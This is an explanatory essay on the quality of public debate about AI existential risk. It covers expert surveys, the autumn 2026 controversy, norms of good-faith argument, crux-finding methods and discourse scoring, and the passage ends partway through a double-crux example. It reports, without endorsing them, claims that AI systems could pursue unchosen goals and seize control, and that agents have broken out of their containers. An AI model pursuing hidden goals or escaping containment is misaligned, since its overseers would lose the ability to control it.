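# The quality of public debate about AI risk: good-faith norms, crux-finding and long-form formats

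## The disagreement about AI risk and the ways it is argued in public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers, company executives, politicians and writers disagree sharply about how large that chance is. They argue about it publicly on stages and podcasts, in newspapers and open letters, and occasionally in research projects that opponents run together. People who rate the risk high are often called "concerned", and people who rate it low are called "sceptics". Many participants also state a personal probability of catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom).

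### What is in dispute

The debate about AI risk mixes several questions: whether an AI system could kill everyone or take control permanently, how likely this is, how soon it might happen, and what governments and companies should do in the meantime. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely has reason to favor different policies from someone who thinks it is likely but decades away.

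Timing has become the most active part of the disagreement. Much of the worry centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. Some forecasters have since shortened their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they roughly mean AI that a company would choose over a team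 of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred.

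Expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* imply that a deadly AI catastrophe is five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of the world's population, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

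Policy positions range from pressing ahead to an outright ban. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted any slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage. In a survey of AI researchers described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

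### Three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the starkest version of the high-risk position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose the goals that result. In their view, a system far more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goals it ended up with. It could destroy humanity without malice, just by using the planet for those goals, and people would get no second attempt. They therefore want an international halt to work on superintelligence.

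Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubts the scenarios themselves. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he separated intelligence, the ability to find means to an end, from the wish to dominate. He argued that evolution happened to give humans both, but that engineers need not build the wish into a machine. He also found the scenarios incoherent, because they require a system brilliant enough to outmanoeuvre humanity yet so obtuse that it wrecks the world by misreading an instruction, and engineers careless enough to give it power without testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their argument needs neither the wish nor the misreading. A system might understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else, because training instilled the wrong goals. The disagreement then depends largely on whether tests would reveal such goals in time.

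Others object to the scenarios on more practical grounds. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright suits over AI, finds it plausible that AI agents will break out of their containers and says some already have. But Butterick regards tales of rogue machines and superviruses as "a vessel for fear" that points to no realistic policy.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that advanced AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change determines the pace of the transformation. This position does not fall between Yudkowsky's and Pinker's. Narayanan and Kapoor had already likened AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute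 in April 2025. The example in the 2026 paper is medicine. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and opponents answer that clinical trials take years whatever a machine discovers. Kapoor and his co-authors agree that trials take years, then ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster.

The same three researchers complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of treating superintelligence as a force that would overcome every institutional obstacle. They prefer a broad set of defences that includes alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but has society's resilience at its centre. They cite their own tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced, as evidence that fully automated research has not arrived. That result could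 soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. It is also more compatible with the forecast of Lifland and his co-authors than it may seem, since agents can speed up a human team's research well before they can do all of it alone.

### The spread of expert opinion

People on every side of the debate cite expert opinion, often from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues published the 2024 data in September 2026. They had surveyed 1,580 researchers who presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, according to the blogger Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power. About 72% wanted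 the field to give safety research more priority.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question about the same outcome in the 2023 round, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 2023 questionnaire contained several differently framed questions about extinction, and only answers to identical wording would show a trend, so these figures don't establish that concern doubled in a year. The gap between the 2023 median and mean is more informative. Half the respondents put the risk at 5% or less, while a minority with very high numbers pulled the average to three times that.

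Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's 2023 round for asking about extinction in a way that inflates the danger. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team reports in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers gave little sign of a fixation on extinction. Both results can be right, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still name a more immediate concern when asked for a worry.

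Individual estimates range just as widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gathers several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping to invent deep learning, says he is not worried. The percentages are not directly comparable because their deadlines and conditions differ.

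Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group gave an estimate of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%, and suspects that loose terminology explains part of such disagreement. Lohn proposes splitting each estimate into certainty that catastrophe will come (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to one. In Lohn's examples the usual single probability equals C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. A policymaker who hears only "25%" therefore cannot tell how much the speaker claims to know. One person who says 25% might hold C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, and so claim to know the odds, while another might hold C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, and know next to nothing. Lohn's measure of plausibility, 1 − N, is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second.

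### September 2026

The argument intensified in the second week of September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". The post went viral and, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), brought questions about self-improving AI to a broader audience. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, but Common Dreams quoted him as adding that "the risk from present models is low". Two days before Coxon's post, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had called racing ahead at all costs absurd. Dozens of members of Congress demanded action. By 14 September several AI chief executives were asking for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.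 A day later, Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026) described fears of extinction as "surging". In polling that autumn, Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and in the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders covered, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

Much of the quarrel was about motives. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the episode a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out, in posts that Ough describes, that accounts belonging to worried activists had spread Coxon's message in its first minutes, and that some funders of their cause had invested in Anthropic. Alexander replied in October that experts without company ties are just as worried, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic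 or OpenAI existed. Amodei's early concern makes it hard to believe that he invented the fear to sell a product, but it does not show that the fear is justified. A sincere warning can also help the business of the person who gives it.

### The formats

One format for public debate about AI risk is the motion debate, often called Oxford-style, a timed contest for and against a fixed proposition. Organisers commonly poll the audience before and after, and the side that gains more of the vote wins. The change in a side's share is called the vote swing. The Munk Debate in Toronto used this format in June 2023 to debate AI's threat to humanity. Speakers get only minutes at a time, so a claim that can be made in seconds but takes ten minutes to check will usually go unrefuted.

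A long-form podcast gives a guest or two opponents an hour or more, which is enough time to work through a point fully. In a written exchange, people answer one another in essays or letters and can look things up between replies. Both formats leave a record that others can search years later. Alexander's case about Amodei, for example, rests on a 62-page debate from October 2013, in which Yudkowsky also took part, and on a podcast interview from 2017.

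An adversarial collaboration is a research project in which people who disagree jointly design the questions or tests meant to settle their dispute, ideally agreeing in advance on which results would support which side. It may have no audience. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefings, have them talk in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, which records what people think with whatever preparation they already have, this gives some idea of what they would think after studying the question.

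### What a debate can do for its audience

A debate can change its listeners' opinions, make their beliefs more accurate, or improve their understanding of the reasons on each side. Any of these can easily happen without the others, so each needs its own measurement. An organiser can detect a change of opinion by asking the same question before and after the debate. Accuracy is harder to measure, because somebody has to know the right answer or wait for it. Nobody can do either for p(doom), so researchers use questions that they can score, much as Todd checked predictions of AI progress against what happened. A listener shows understanding by stating the case she rejects in terms that its supporters would accept, and she may learn to do so without changing her vote.

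Suppose an undecided listener attends a debate on the motion that AI threatens human existence. A fluent speaker says that most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity. Nobody has time to correct this, and she votes for the motion. The debate has changed her opinion but left her with a false belief. Over half of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of this outcome at one in ten or higher, which is far from expecting it. She also couldn't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares think training will produce dangerous goals, or why Pinker doubts it. A sceptic who assured her that only a few cranks worry could have misled her just as badly in the other direction.

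Most of the available evidence measures only how opinions change. Audience votes do this by design, as do surveys that ask people for their probability of catastrophe before and after an event. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* arrived with a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023, probably in part because people who were already worried chose to come. If that audience had moved towards the researchers' figure, Pinker might have called the change progress, while Yudkowsky might have called it complacency. Nobody knows the true probability, so such a survey cannot show which of them would be right.

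## Norms of good-faith argument and what they rule out

Nobody can yet check which side of the AI risk debate is right, so anyone judging the debate's quality has to look at how the participants argue. Philosophers, political scientists and bloggers have written rules for this. Most aim at good faith, which means making sincere claims, being ready to be corrected and treating the other side fairly. These writers disagree about whether to presume good faith in an opponent. That question became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when much of the public argument about AI concerned the motives of people warning about its risks.

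### Types of dialogue

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, thought that judging a move in an argument requires knowing what kind of conversation it belongs to. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), he and Erik Krabbe sorted conversations by their starting point and goal. In a persuasion dialogue, two people hold conflicting opinions, and each tries to convince the other from premises the other accepts. In an inquiry, the participants pool evidence to establish or refute a claim. A negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and aims at a deal. In a quarrel, each party mainly wants to verbally attack the other. Walton and Krabbe also described information-seeking and deliberation about what to do.

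A move that is acceptable in one kind of dialogue can be worthless in another. Threatening to walk out is normal in a negotiation, but it gives nobody a reason to believe a claim. Walton traced many fallacies to one party shifting between kinds of dialogue without the other's agreement. Suppose two researchers disagree about when AI could do AI research unaided. One says 2028, the other says 2040, and they settle on 2034 because they are tired of arguing. They have shifted from persuasion to negotiation. The date reflects how much each was willing to concede, but people who hear it will take it for a considered forecast.

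Some shifts between types of dialogue are harmless. A debater can stop to ask what a company's safety tests involve, for example, and can then return to the argument better informed. Stage debates have a problem that is harder to fix, because the speakers talk as if they were trying to persuade each other while they compete for the audience's votes. A speaker who concedes a good point, as one should in a persuasion dialogue, is therefore competing badly.

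### Rules for a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst of the University of Amsterdam developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a joint attempt to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. Their *Argumentation, Communication, and Fallacies* (1992) gives ten rules for such a discussion and explains each fallacy as a breach of one of them.

| Rule | What it asks of the parties | What it forbids |
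|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Let each other put forward claims and doubts | Threats, taboos, and personal attacks that aim to shut someone out of the discussion |
| Burden of proof | Defend your claim when someone asks you to | Answering a request for reasons with "prove me wrong" |
| Standpoint | Attack the claim that the other party actually made | Straw men |
| Relevance | Defend your claim with arguments that bear on it | Proving something else, or playing on feelings instead of arguing |
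| Unexpressed premise | Own what your argument silently assumes | Denying an assumption you relied on, or inventing one for your opponent |
| Starting point | Respect what both sides have accepted | Passing off a disputed premise as common ground, or going back on an agreed one |
| Argument scheme | Choose a suitable form of argument and use it correctly | Bad analogies, slippery slopes with missing steps, popularity as proof |
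| Validity | Make sure the conclusion follows once every premise is explicit | Inferring that tests guarantee safety because safety requires tests |
| Closure | Withdraw a claim you failed to defend, and drop doubts the other side has answered | Repeating a refuted claim, or treating a failed proof as proof of the opposite |
| Usage | Speak clearly and interpret others with care | Vagueness, and sliding between two meanings of a word |

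Some of these rules are easy to apply to a debate about AI. Anyone with a transcript can check whether a speaker attacked a claim that the other side actually made. The argument scheme rule is much harder to apply, because many arguments about AI rest on analogies with nuclear weapons, electricity or human evolution, and the two sides usually disagree about whether the analogy holds. Following all ten rules also doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, since both sides can start from the same false belief about, for example, how AI companies train their systems.

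### Stating the other side's case

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out four steps for critics, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target wishes he had put it that way himself. Next, the critic lists the points on which they agree, especially unusual ones, and then mentions anything he has learned from the target. Only then may he criticize. Dennett's reason was partly tactical, since a target who has just heard a fair account of his own view is more willing to listen to objections. However, a speaker with a two-minute slot would not have time for all four steps.

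Steelmanning looks similar but can draw a debater away from what an opponent actually believes. It means answering the strongest version of an argument, even if nobody present has offered that version. Rob Bensinger argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that this should be an occasional exercise. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has funded work on AI risk, complaining that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". For instance, a sceptic might decide that the best case for worrying about AI concerns criminals who misuse it. Even a generous answer to that case would not address Yudkowsky's argument, which does not depend on criminal misuse.

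Bensinger would rather have people try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this test in a post for Econlib (2011), after his fellow economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who held doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. Caplan wanted scholars compared with scholars and entertainers with entertainers, and he thought that passing was a sign of objectivity. One reader pointed out that the test unfairly favours people with minority views, who pick up the majority's arguments by living among them. By the same reasoning, it would have been easier in 2013 for someone worried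 about AI to imitate a sceptic than for a sceptic to imitate them.

*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024) takes the opposite side. Zack Davis, a programmer and blogger, is usually more interested in how the world works than in what other people think about it. Programmers routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with improvements, and Davis sees no reason to treat arguments differently. Requiring critics to pass the Ideological Turing Test first would also silence people who have spotted a real flaw but could never pass for a believer. Davis does ask for a restatement when someone keeps attacking a straw man. A reader's comment under the essay arguably settles most of this disagreement by suggesting steelmanning for positions and the Ideological Turing Test for people. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a safety test would work should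 look for the best argument on each side, while a debater who tells an audience what Yudkowsky or Pinker believes should be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test.

Researchers have run versions of the ideological Turing test. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, recruited 200 people from each side of three divisive topics in Britain, 1,200 in all, and asked them for reasons both for and against their own position. People on the opposite side then rated the reasons. An argument passed if opponents agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. Brand and colleagues found high mutual understanding on all three topics, and the people who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Tolerant people may simply listen better, though, so this doesn't show that practising the test makes anyone more tolerant.

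American partisans also did well. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 746 readers each judged whether 16 political statements came from real partisans or impostors, with a bonus of up to $4 for correct guesses. A 1972 experiment, recounted by Econlib, had a more lopsided result. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of 40 statements that doves had written while posing as hawks, compared with 11 of 40 from fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 statements by hawks posing as doves and 8 of 40 from fellow doves. The doves had exaggerated how extreme hawks were, but a difference of five statements is weak evidence for any general claim about the two camps.

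Only an experiment that assigns people a side can isolate the effect of arguing for it. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants argue either their own or the opposite side of a political issue, in a debate or in writing. Arguing the opposite side reduced hostility and shifted people's own stance. The shift in stance complicates using the exercise to improve understanding, because it can change people's opinions whether or not the position they argue is correct.

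### The LessWrong lists and their critics

Much of the early argument about AI risk took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and some of its members have tried to write down its standards. For *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), Duncan Sabien picked thirteen writers he admired, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and noted what they did more often than other people. He warns that good discussion takes effort, then gives ten guidelines. Five concern a speaker's own thinking. Speakers should say nothing plainly false, separate what they observed from what they inferred, state how confident they are, make their claims testable or admit that the claims aren't, and keep at least two explanations in mind. The other five concern how speakers treat the person they are arguing with. They should treat that person as someone who also wants the truth, distinguish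 what the person said from what they think it implies, let the person restate a clumsy point, avoid exploiting ambiguous words, and take the greatest care with claims about what the person is thinking.

Sabien's explanations are more useful than the bare list. To show why people should attach numbers to their beliefs, he recalls a group that agreed there was "a very real chance" of some outcome, though one member meant 20% and another 80%. He also doubts that even a fifth of the straw men he meets are deliberate. Someone hears claim A, finds it obvious that A implies B, and attacks B without noticing the inference. A sceptic may hear "AI could pursue goals that nobody chose" and sincerely believe that the speaker predicted a machine with a lust for power. Asking the sceptic to spell out the inference might clear up the misunderstanding, but accusing him of dishonesty would not.

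*Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (Bensinger, 2023) is a rival list that covers much of the same ground. Bensinger asks people to avoid "symmetric weapons", techniques that win arguments equally well whether the user is right or wrong, and to answer arguments with arguments, never with threats or the exposure of private information. People should let others discuss one point without taking a stand on the whole dispute. They should also consider alternative hypotheses, test claims, use concrete language, quantify their uncertainty and stay with the questions that could change someone's conclusion. The ninth element, goodwill, means being civil and favouring forgiveness over punishment.

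That element provoked Davis (2023), whose *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* compares these lists to a guide for building "physicist motors". Every motor obeys the laws of physics, and different jobs call for different designs. In the same way, Davis argues, the basic principles of reasoning explain why a given rule of discussion works, and a list that omits the explanation mixes reasoning with etiquette. The principles do explain most of Bensinger's elements, such as the rule against threats, which work equally well for true and false beliefs. But Davis can't see why a rough, unforgiving forum should reach wrong answers more often than a polite one.

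Davis also defends traditional adversarial debate. People tend to search for reasons that support what they already believe, so a debate gives each side an advocate with a motive to search thoroughly, and lets third parties compare the results. A friendly conversation may include nobody who wants to find the mistake. Davis concedes that debate has serious defects. Debaters rarely change their own minds, they have no incentive to reveal evidence that helps the other side, and whoever chose the motion did much of the important thinking before anyone spoke.

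One commenter on *Rationalist Discourse Is Like Physicist Motors* said that without goodwill most people take disagreement as an insult and defend themselves instead of weighing evidence. Davis suggested a better version of this argument, which is that it's safer to err towards gentleness because a comment that is too harsh may start a long fight, while one that is too gentle only loses a little clarity. Davis remained sceptical, but said the objection would have read differently if Bensinger had given that reason. Bensinger agreed that goodwill looked odd on the list and said he could not yet explain exactly why it matters.

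Davis is right that politeness and sound reasoning are separate, and a debate about AI can be courteous and full of errors. The defenders have the stronger practical argument, since a rule that keeps people listening does affect which errors they correct. Neither side offers an experiment to test whether this effect is large enough to offset the errors that politeness hides. The lists also come from a community where worry about AI is common, so a sceptic might fairly ask who gets to enforce them. One reader complained that Sabien had blocked some people who disagreed about the norms, which kept them from making their case under his post.

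### Whether to presume good faith

In law and in dictionaries, "bad faith" generally means deliberate deception, as when a company negotiates with a union but has no intention of compromising. Davis (2023), in *Assume Bad Faith*, applies the term more broadly, to anyone whose apparent reasons differ from his real ones. On this view, the difference between lying and unconscious bias matters little to a listener, who ends up with the same false belief either way. A researcher who sincerely underrates a danger because his career depends on doing so therefore acts in good faith by the ordinary definition but in bad faith by Davis's.

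Davis thinks hidden motives are so common that treating them as a scandal makes no sense. When two people disagree about the date of a concert and one has just checked the website, the other changes his mind at once. Disagreements that drag on therefore suggest that people have motives besides finding the truth. Davis imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist arguing before a regulator about whether a gas harms birds. The owner wants to build on a wetland and the environmentalist wants to stop him, but the regulator has authority only over birds, so they argue about birds. People who argue about the probability of extinction may likewise be fighting over who should bear the burden of slowing AI down.

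Long disagreement, at least about AI, does not by itself show hidden motives. Davis relies on a theorem of the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and each one's current probability is common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Readers objected that real people start from different priors, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that even ideal reasoners will agree in a reasonable time. Also, nobody can look up the date of the first superintelligence, so two honest people could disagree about it for years.

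The LessWrong post *On “aiming for convergence on truth”* (gjm, 2023) defends Sabien's presumption of good faith. Its example is two people disputing a point of theoretical physics before a less expert audience. If one does the calculation and the other offers a loose but persuasive argument, the audience will follow the loose argument and admire the wrong person. Once either suspects the other of playing to the audience, he is tempted to do it too, and presuming good faith delays that spiral. Sabien asks only that people give others a chance or two more than they otherwise would, because those who are really acting in bad faith will usually show it soon enough. People also have a poor record of reading their opponents' motives. Morgan (2025), in *We shouldn’t assume bad intent from those we disagree with*, traces the term "motive attribution asymmetry", the habit of seeing good intentions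 on one's own side and bad ones on the other, to five cross-cultural studies in 2014.

Sabien later argued that people who expect to be exploited help create a world in which they are right. Davis answered with a small model in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* (2026). Jade and Ruby look at a series of grey objects. Jade wrongly sees 20% of them as green, and Ruby wrongly sees 20% as red. If they "cooperate" by each accepting what the other cares about, they agree that 20% are green and 20% are red. They feel better about this result, but they now have twice as many errors as either had alone. Sabien's guidelines explicitly warn against this kind of compromise and tell both people to look for the truth. Davis replies that the advice is correct but gives them no way to follow it.

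In practice the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. In most cases, Davis recommends answering the argument and leaving motives alone. If the other person keeps dodging, Davis would name a specific motive, which that person can then deny or explain, instead of vaguely accusing them of bad faith. Sabien would permit this if the accuser shows their evidence and says what would change their mind.

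### The accusation that AI companies warn for profit

Those conditions are a fair standard for judging the accusation that dominated September and October 2026. Alexander distinguishes three forms of it. In the first, companies talk about danger to advertise their products, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone should also be able to do a firm's paperwork. In the second, they want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the third and most popular, they want rules so strict that only a few large, well-connected firms could comply.

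Alexander calls all three clearly false. He cites the survey of mostly academic researchers, Amodei's warnings from before Anthropic existed, and people who left companies and kept warning. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although that could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander also retells a New Yorker story about OpenAI in 2017. An adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race, and recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win. If the adviser's memory is accurate, leaders of the same company had quite different motives, so it is hard to attribute a single motive to "the companies".

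A sincere warning can also serve the company's interests. A chief executive can believe that AI may kill everyone and still favour the version of a law that hurts his competitors.

How much a motive matters depends on what the speaker asks of the audience. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A company then issues a warning, as it would for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The listener should now put the chance at 50%, because the warning is nine times as likely if the system is dangerous, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. If the company profits from fear and would warn 90% of the time either way, the listener learns nothing from the warning and should stay at 10%. The listener shouldn't go lower, because proof of a profit motive can make a warning uninformative but can't show that the system is safe.

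Motive is therefore relevant when a company asks people to trust its word, for example about experiments on a model that no outsider may examine, and when people consider what the company may have left out. Raising motives is an evasion when someone does it to avoid an argument that anyone can inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training cannot reliably instil chosen goals is right or wrong regardless of who profits from it. A critic can also test the charge about regulation by reading the proposed law and working out which firms could afford to obey it.

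The same standard applies to the critics. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk, a "doomer cult", and trying to link AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged after Coxon's resignation. Many accounts spreading them had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to industry-aligned political groups such as Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz funds some of that political work. Johnston also found prominent critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss fears about AI as corporate hype.

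Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so we can't use the analysis to estimate what share of all sceptics have a financial interest. We would also expect a sudden surge after a viral post if unconnected people were reacting to the same news. The finding shows that interested parties amplified the backlash, which is a good reason to check their factual claims but not a reason to believe that AI is dangerous.

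Johnston acknowledges that many groups warning about AI are well funded, and some of the money has ties to the industry they warn about. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and one of the field's biggest donors, also invested in that round. These investments give both donors a stake in Anthropic's success, though a donor who wanted only profit could have skipped the research grants. Listeners should know about such ties on both sides, but they still have to evaluate the arguments.

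### A short exchange, rule by rule

An invented exchange shows how the rules work together. Nadia, who is concerned about AI, begins by telling Paul, a sceptic, "I'd say there's a one in five chance that AI takes control from us for good, because training gives developers too little say over a system's goals." Her reason meets the burden of proof, and her estimate follows Sabien's guideline on stating confidence.

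Paul answers, "So you think chatbots will wake up and hate us." He breaks the standpoint rule, perhaps unknowingly. Nadia replies, "No, my argument doesn't require them to hate us. Could you put it in your own words before you answer it?" She corrects him without accusing him of anything, in keeping with Sabien's presumption of good faith. She also asks him to take Rapoport's first step.

Paul says, "You think a system could learn a goal nobody chose and that tests would miss it. I think they'd catch it, because developers would try it on small tasks first." This is the best of the six lines because he restates her view fairly, keeps to the relevance rule and finds a possible crux, a belief that, if it changed, would change someone's conclusion.

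Nadia spoils the discussion by replying, "You would say that, with your shares in a chip company." Paul has offered an argument that anyone can assess, so his shares are irrelevant. Under pragma-dialectics, her reply breaks the freedom rule because it disqualifies him as a participant. It also falls short of Sabien's standard for claims about other people's minds. The shares would have been worth mentioning if Paul had asked the audience to trust him about secret test results.

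Paul ends by saying, "I do own them, so don't take my word for it. But you haven't shown that tests would miss a bad goal, so we're safe." His first sentence is candid, but his second breaks the closure rule, because Nadia's failure to prove her claim doesn't prove his.

### Scoring the quality of an argument

Researchers comparing whole debates need scores that different people can reproduce. Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and two colleagues built the best-known instrument for this, the Discourse Quality Index, in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). They designed it for parliaments and drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that citizens should settle public questions by the force of the better argument. Coders split a debate into speeches and score each one that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what somebody should or shouldn't do.

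The index has seven categories. Participation records whether someone interrupted the speaker. The level of justification runs from 0, for a demand without a reason, to 3, for at least two complete justifications; a reason counts as complete only if the speaker explains how it supports the demand. The third category records whether the speaker appeals to the interests of a particular group or to the common good. Coders also score respect for the groups that a policy would help, respect for other people's demands, and respect for counterarguments. The last category, constructive politics, gives a higher score to a speaker who proposes a compromise than to one who only repeats a position.

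Steenbergen and his colleagues tried the index on a debate in the British House of Commons and reported close agreement between two independent coders. They used several measures, including Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of speeches on which the coders agree and e is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when most speeches get the same score. If coders agree on 90% of speeches but would have agreed on 80% by chance, kappa is only 0.5.

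The index doesn't measure truth, even when coders agree. A speaker who gives two well-connected but false reasons earns the top score for justification, above one who gives a single correct reason. The index also leaves out sincerity, which Habermas considered essential, because coders can't observe it. Courtesy raises a score even when the speaker only wants to look reasonable. Some of the scoring would also suit debates about AI poorly. Nearly everyone who argues about human extinction appeals to the common good, so that category would barely distinguish speakers. Credit for compromise makes sense when legislators must pass a budget, but there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between two estimates of p(doom) is right. A sceptic who interrupts to ask what "superintelligence" means would lower the participation score while making the debate easier to follow.

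## How crux-finding works and when it fails

Two people can follow every rule of good-faith argument and still spend an evening on points that would change neither of their minds. A sceptic and a researcher worried about AI risk might argue for an hour about how many jobs AI will replace, although no answer would change what either thinks about the risk of extinction. People who look for cruxes try to avoid this by asking, at each turn, whether settling the point under discussion would affect their conclusion.

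### Double crux and its steps

The best-known method for finding cruxes is double crux, which comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR instructors were teaching it by 2015, and Duncan Sabien, who worked there then, wrote the public description in 2016.

His example is a dispute about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. One person favours uniforms because he thinks they make it harder for rich and poor children to judge each other by their clothes, and would change his mind if that turned out to be false. The other thinks uniforms don't have this effect, but would support them if they did. Whether uniforms have this effect is then a double crux. CFAR counts finding one as a victory even before anyone has checked the facts, because the two people now agree that schools should require uniforms if they have this effect and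 shouldn't if they don't.

Suppose that Ana, who is concerned about AI, and Ben, a sceptic, try the method. They start by finding a disagreement: she calls AI dangerous and he calls it safe. Next they make it concrete by agreeing that the question is existential risk from AI and each stating a p(doom), hers 20% and his 2%. Some disagreements disappear at this step because the two people turn out to have meant different things by the same word.

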